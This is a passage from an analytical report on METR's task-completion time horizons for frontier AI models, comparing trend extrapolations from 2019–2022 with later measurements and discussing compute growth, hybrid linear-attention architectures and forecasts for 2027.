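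They used 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take one minute to 30 hours. One of these, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. The last seven are research problems that take eight hours each.

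Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people needed 30 and 120 minutes, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

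A model with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task, because 0.86 × ln(60/12) is 1.38 and σ(1.38) is 80%. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon, and that ratio is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. For a five-hour task, 0.86 × ln(60/300) is −1.38, and the chance falls to 20%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses that the hours in a time horizon are the time a person would take to do the task, not the time an AI system can work by itself. It also reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

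### The points from 2019 to 2022

Only three of the models METR measured were released before 2023. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page, lists their horizons with the release dates METR uses, and Epoch AI gives the intervals.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 4 to 15 seconds |
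| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 14 to 59 seconds |

All three values are uncertain. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that the company described as equivalent. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to attempt the longer tasks, so they scored it zero on all of them. Some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, which the formula does not correct for. GPT-3.5's horizon falls between 30 seconds and one minute, a range that contains no tasks.

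### Three extrapolations to February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. How closely would extending the 2017 to 2022 trend have predicted this figure?

A generous version starts from GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's revised results. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 is about 1,059 days, or 5.1 doublings:

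3.5 minutes × 2^(1,059/207) ≈ 121 minutes

Extrapolating the trend gives a horizon of two hours in February 2026, a sixth of the measured 12 hours. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until July 2027, about 17 months later. Horizons had to double about every 138 days to grow from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours by February 2026.

Even this calculation uses information that nobody had in 2022, because the 207-day figure comes from a fit to models released as late as April 2025. A fit to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 alone gives a doubling time of 289 days. Extending that trend to February 2026 gives 19 minutes, and the measured value is 37 times as long. The trend was already too low for GPT-4, for which it gives 1.5 minutes.

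Three points are too few for a reliable trend, though. METR dates GPT-2 to its announcement in February 2019, while Epoch AI lists the largest version under November of that year. Using the later date shortens the doubling time to 238 days and more than doubles the forecast for February 2026, to 42 minutes. A forecaster in 2022 could have chosen either date, and both forecasts would have been far too low. METR's tasks didn't exist in 2022, so this exercise tests the trend rather than any real forecaster.

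### How far to trust the 12 hours

Measurement error could account for some of the gap. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
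|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, partly because METR did not run the pre-2023 models on the new tasks but kept their old values.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a mistake in how it had fitted the curves. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. An error of that size matters little here, because another 20% reduction would lower the 12 hours to 9.6, still nearly five times the two hours that the 207-day trend gives.

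The shortage of long tasks is more serious. Of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more, only five have lengths measured by timing people who completed them, and METR estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in the older data only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of most leading models in 2025. The topics of those tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even by accident. *Against the METR graph*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, adds that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

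These criticisms cast much more doubt on the exact values than on the conclusion that growth was faster than the old trend. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Extending the trend from GPT-4 with a 207-day doubling time gives 95 minutes for that date, which is below the bottom of the interval. Kwa and colleagues also note that the slope is more reliable than any single point, because errors tend to affect all models together, as when an easy set of tasks makes every model look better. Training aimed at METR's topics would be an exception, since it would raise only the newer models' horizons.

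By early 2026 the method was nearing the limit of what it could measure. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the larger set of tasks as nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Epoch's index and the change in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places the other models relative to them.

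Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best score at each date, joined at the point that gave the best fit, which was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration of about 90%. The uncertainty is large. The second rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the first, and the change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the statistical test.

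We can infer very little about 2017 to 2022 from this finding, because the data begin in December 2021. Epoch left out 2019 and 2020, for which it had only two points on the frontier. The slower period therefore covers one year of the era in this report and more than a year after it.

The best scores from the early part of the series also rose unevenly:

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 |
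| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

The index rose by nearly 15 points in the three months to March 2022, then by 8 in the next two years. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore be a recovery from an unusually slow year after GPT-4. The early values are too uncertain to confirm this, since Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122.

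The old trend's error is also much smaller on this scale. Adding 8.3 points a year to GPT-4's score gives about 148 for November 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. That six-point gap equals four to five months of progress at the later rate. The two measures give different results partly because they cover different skills. METR's tasks require many steps in a row, whereas many benchmarks consist of separate questions that each need one answer.

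### Why growth sped up

Epoch notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and with more reinforcement learning at the leading companies. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it by giving it problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding the attempts that succeed, so it learns from results as well as from text people wrote. Chain-of-thought prompting had already led models to write out steps in 2022, but only through the wording of the prompt.

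The dates fit this explanation imperfectly. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, after Epoch's entire interval for the bend. However, two straight lines describe the trend only crudely, and a jump late in 2024 can pull the fitted bend to an earlier date. In METR's data, Epoch finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which fits the explanation much better.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that a related cause was developers starting to train models for long sequences of actions. They compared 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 with 32 by o1. The GPT-4 model failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so only twice. The main problem became giving up too early, which accounted for 16 of o1's failures. They allow that this kind of training could provide a one-time gain, after which growth would slow.

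Higher running costs are another possible explanation. A model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer needs much more compute per task. In episode 47 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), METR's David Rein discusses whether part of the growth in time horizons comes from spending more on each attempt. If it does, horizons measured at a fixed cost per task would have grown more slowly.

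### Whether compute growth lasts

Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that compute for the largest models doubled every 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. Starting from GPT-3, that rate gives about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for August 2025. The next table compares this projection with Epoch's estimates and includes time horizons from METR's original tasks.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% time horizon |
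|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 minutes |

GPT-5 used nearly three times as much training compute as forecast, which is within the forecast's interval. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 20 times the forecast amount. A forecaster in 2022 would have been right that growth would continue but would have underestimated the largest runs.

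The table also shows that the link between training compute and results changed. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute grew 68-fold and the horizon 36-fold. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute grew only about threefold, while the horizon grew 26-fold. Grok 4 had more than seven times GPT-5's training compute and a slightly shorter horizon. These compute figures are estimates because the companies don't publish them, and Epoch's range for GPT-5 is 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the top of that range is less than ten times GPT-4's compute. A 2022 forecast based on training compute alone would have missed most of GPT-5's gain.

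Kwa and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can expand the compute used to train or run models by many more powers of ten within five years. The arithmetic supports their doubt. If the compute for a single run doubled every six months, it would grow 1,024-fold in five years. Suppose chips gave twice as many operations per dollar every two years. The same money would then buy 5.7 times as much compute after five years, and spending on a single run would still have to grow about 180-fold. Kwa and colleagues expect better algorithms to make up for part of any slowdown in compute growth.

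### Whether wide abilities become long, reliable work

By 2022 transformers could do a little of almost everything, and later results show that the same kind of system could learn to carry out much longer tasks. In the original data, the 80% time horizon, which requires more reliable performance, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled almost exactly as fast, every 204 days. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

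Most paid work requires better odds than that. If a project consisted of eight such 25-minute tasks, each with an independent 80% chance of success, GPT-5 would finish all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). In practice the failures aren't independent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in which group could use the model well, but that is hard to know beforehand.

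METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, because a program has to be able to grade them. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance followed a similar trend on messy and tidy tasks, with no plateau.

Background knowledge creates a further gap. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to solve real problems from METR's software. AI models from 2024 did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes, and no model completed it in about 30 attempts. A 12-hour horizon on METR's scale could therefore correspond to an hour or two of work for an experienced employee.

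### Whether robots follow

RT-1 depended on demonstrations that people recorded one by one, so a forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have expected robots to improve more slowly than software.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Tesla's self-driving software improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. A doubling every 207 days, by comparison, is 1.8 a year. Over five years, the first rate gives an eightfold gain and the second about 450-fold. METR cautions that the data for many of the other fields in the paper are less robust than its own.

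Progress in self-driving cars may be a poor guide to progress in robots that handle objects. A car on public roads has to be far more reliable than a robot arm in a test kitchen, but it has fewer kinds of movement to learn, and its owners collect data just by driving it. The driving result supports a forecast of slower progress in the physical world, but it doesn't show how much slower progress would be for household or factory robots.

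### Cheaper attention before 2023

The transformer's oldest known weakness is that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. By 2022, researchers had proposed dozens of versions that needed less computation. Some let each token draw only on nearby tokens or a selected few. Others, called linear attention, changed the order of the calculation.

Without softmax, the attention formula would be (QKᵀ)V. Matrix multiplication gives the same result if one computes KᵀV first:

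(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

For n tokens and vectors of length d, the left side takes on the order of n² × d operations and the right side n × d². With 5,000 tokens and d = 64, the left side takes 1.6 billion operations and the right side 20 million, about 78 times fewer. This shortcut doesn't work with softmax, which requires the full table of scores. Linear attention replaces softmax with a simpler function applied to the queries and keys separately.

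The drawback is that KᵀV is a 64 by 64 table, however long the text is. All the information that later tokens can use has to fit into those 4,096 numbers, so a detail from page one, such as a telephone number, can get lost. Full attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, so it can retrieve the exact one.

By 2023, none of the versions of attention that needed less computation had replaced the original outside a few niches. Each had a drawback, and the benefit was small for texts of ordinary length. Programmers had also found ways to compute full attention exactly without storing the whole n-by-n table, which removed much of the memory problem. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog post that predicts a successor to the transformer, cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that no programming technique can avoid the quadratic growth in computation. The proof relies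 on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computation. If the conjecture holds, any method that avoids this growth has to compute something other than full attention.

### The Rush and Frankle wager

The researcher Jonathan Frankle made a public bet with Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, that the transformer would keep its lead. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027.

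Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle. Two Metaculus users, will_aldred and elifland, turned the bet into a forecasting question, and in October 2024 the community gave transformers a 72% probability of still leading. The probability was 90% in a February 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) and 98% in October 2025, with 19 forecasters. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, the price was only 64% in April 2026. One trader there had given up a bet against transformers because they expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of new architectures.

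If Frankle wins, the 98% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the 64% forecast gets 0.13. If he loses, the scores are 0.96 and 0.41. Small groups made the two forecasts in different months, so the gap between the forecasts may mean little. It could also reflect doubt about what the judges will count as "Transformer-like".

That doubt is reasonable, because several newer models are hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (October 2025) use full attention in one of every four layers and a form of linear attention in the other three. Alibaba kept this ratio in Qwen3.5 (February 2026). Only the full-attention layers store a key and value for every token, which cuts the memory needed for keys and values by 75%. The linear layers update a fixed-size summary one token at a time, much as a recurrent network does, but developers can still train them in parallel.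 The full-attention layers can recover exact details that the summaries lose.

"Transformer-like" seems broad enough to include these hybrids, which favours Frankle. Apart from the changed layers, their design comes directly from the transformer, from tokens to pretraining, and they still need some full attention to work well. A stricter definition, under which every layer must let each token draw on every other, would rule out three quarters of a hybrid's layers. A win for Frankle would therefore be weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model could lose most of its attention layers and still count as transformer-like. The leading American companies also keep the designs of their best models secret, so the judges may have to guess how some of the record-holding models are built.

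Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told students he would bet on finding another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. He set no date, so nobody can score the prediction yet.

### Scores for forecasts of time horizons

METR's seven-month trend, published in March 2025, did fairly well in its first year. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all reached the predicted task length one to three months early. These errors were small but all in the same direction, and the gap had grown considerably by Opus 4.6.

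A much faster forecast failed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, included a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. tdko, a user of the forum LessWrong, read the graph to mean that the 80% time horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August, so the horizon would have had to double every 45 days to reach four hours in time. tdko took this as strong evidence against the curve. But tdko also expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year, and three months later Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon.

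Neither result shows which curve is right. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Over two years, a one-time increase in the growth rate in 2024 would look almost the same as a gentle, continuous acceleration.

### Fast and slow views of 2027

Forecasts for 2027 differ mainly in which past period they extrapolate from. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, as the point where AI could have very large effects. The table starts from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and applies four doubling times.

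| Doubling time | Where it comes from | One working month | Horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models from 2024 | January 2027 | 2,700 hours |
| 131 days | Models from 2023 | June 2027 | 470 hours |
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | April 2028 | 120 hours |
| 289 days | GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | February 2029 | 63 hours |

METR published the 89-day and 131-day figures before its correction of March 2026, which would lengthen them by a few per cent. The dates depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true starting point were 6 hours instead of 12, each date would be only one doubling later, which is 89 days in the first row and 207 in the third.

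Kwa and colleagues' central forecast, based on the long-term trend, was a one-month horizon in mid-2029. They wrote that growth at the 2024 to 2025 rate would bring it as early as 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster rate because only seven leading models supported it, but they expected growth to speed up once AI systems could do much of the work of AI research, which they thought likely when horizons reached tens of hours. They also argued that growth must at some point become faster than exponential if anyone builds a system that can do every task an expert can, whatever its length, because such a system would have an infinite horizon.

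The case for slower growth rests on limits to compute and the chance that the gains from reinforcement learning were a one-time boost. The critics in Transformer and *How to game the METR plot* object instead that the graph may be a poor guide to real work, whatever the rate of growth.

The fast view has the better record since 2023. Projections from the old 207-day doubling time underestimated Opus 4.6's time horizon by a factor of six, and METR's published series shows no slowdown up to that point. But the last two rows of the table show that a rate can hold for years and then change, since nothing in the results for the 2019 to 2022 models indicated the change that followed. A one-month horizon in 2027 is plausible on this evidence. METR would need a new set of tasks to detect it, because its current set can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.
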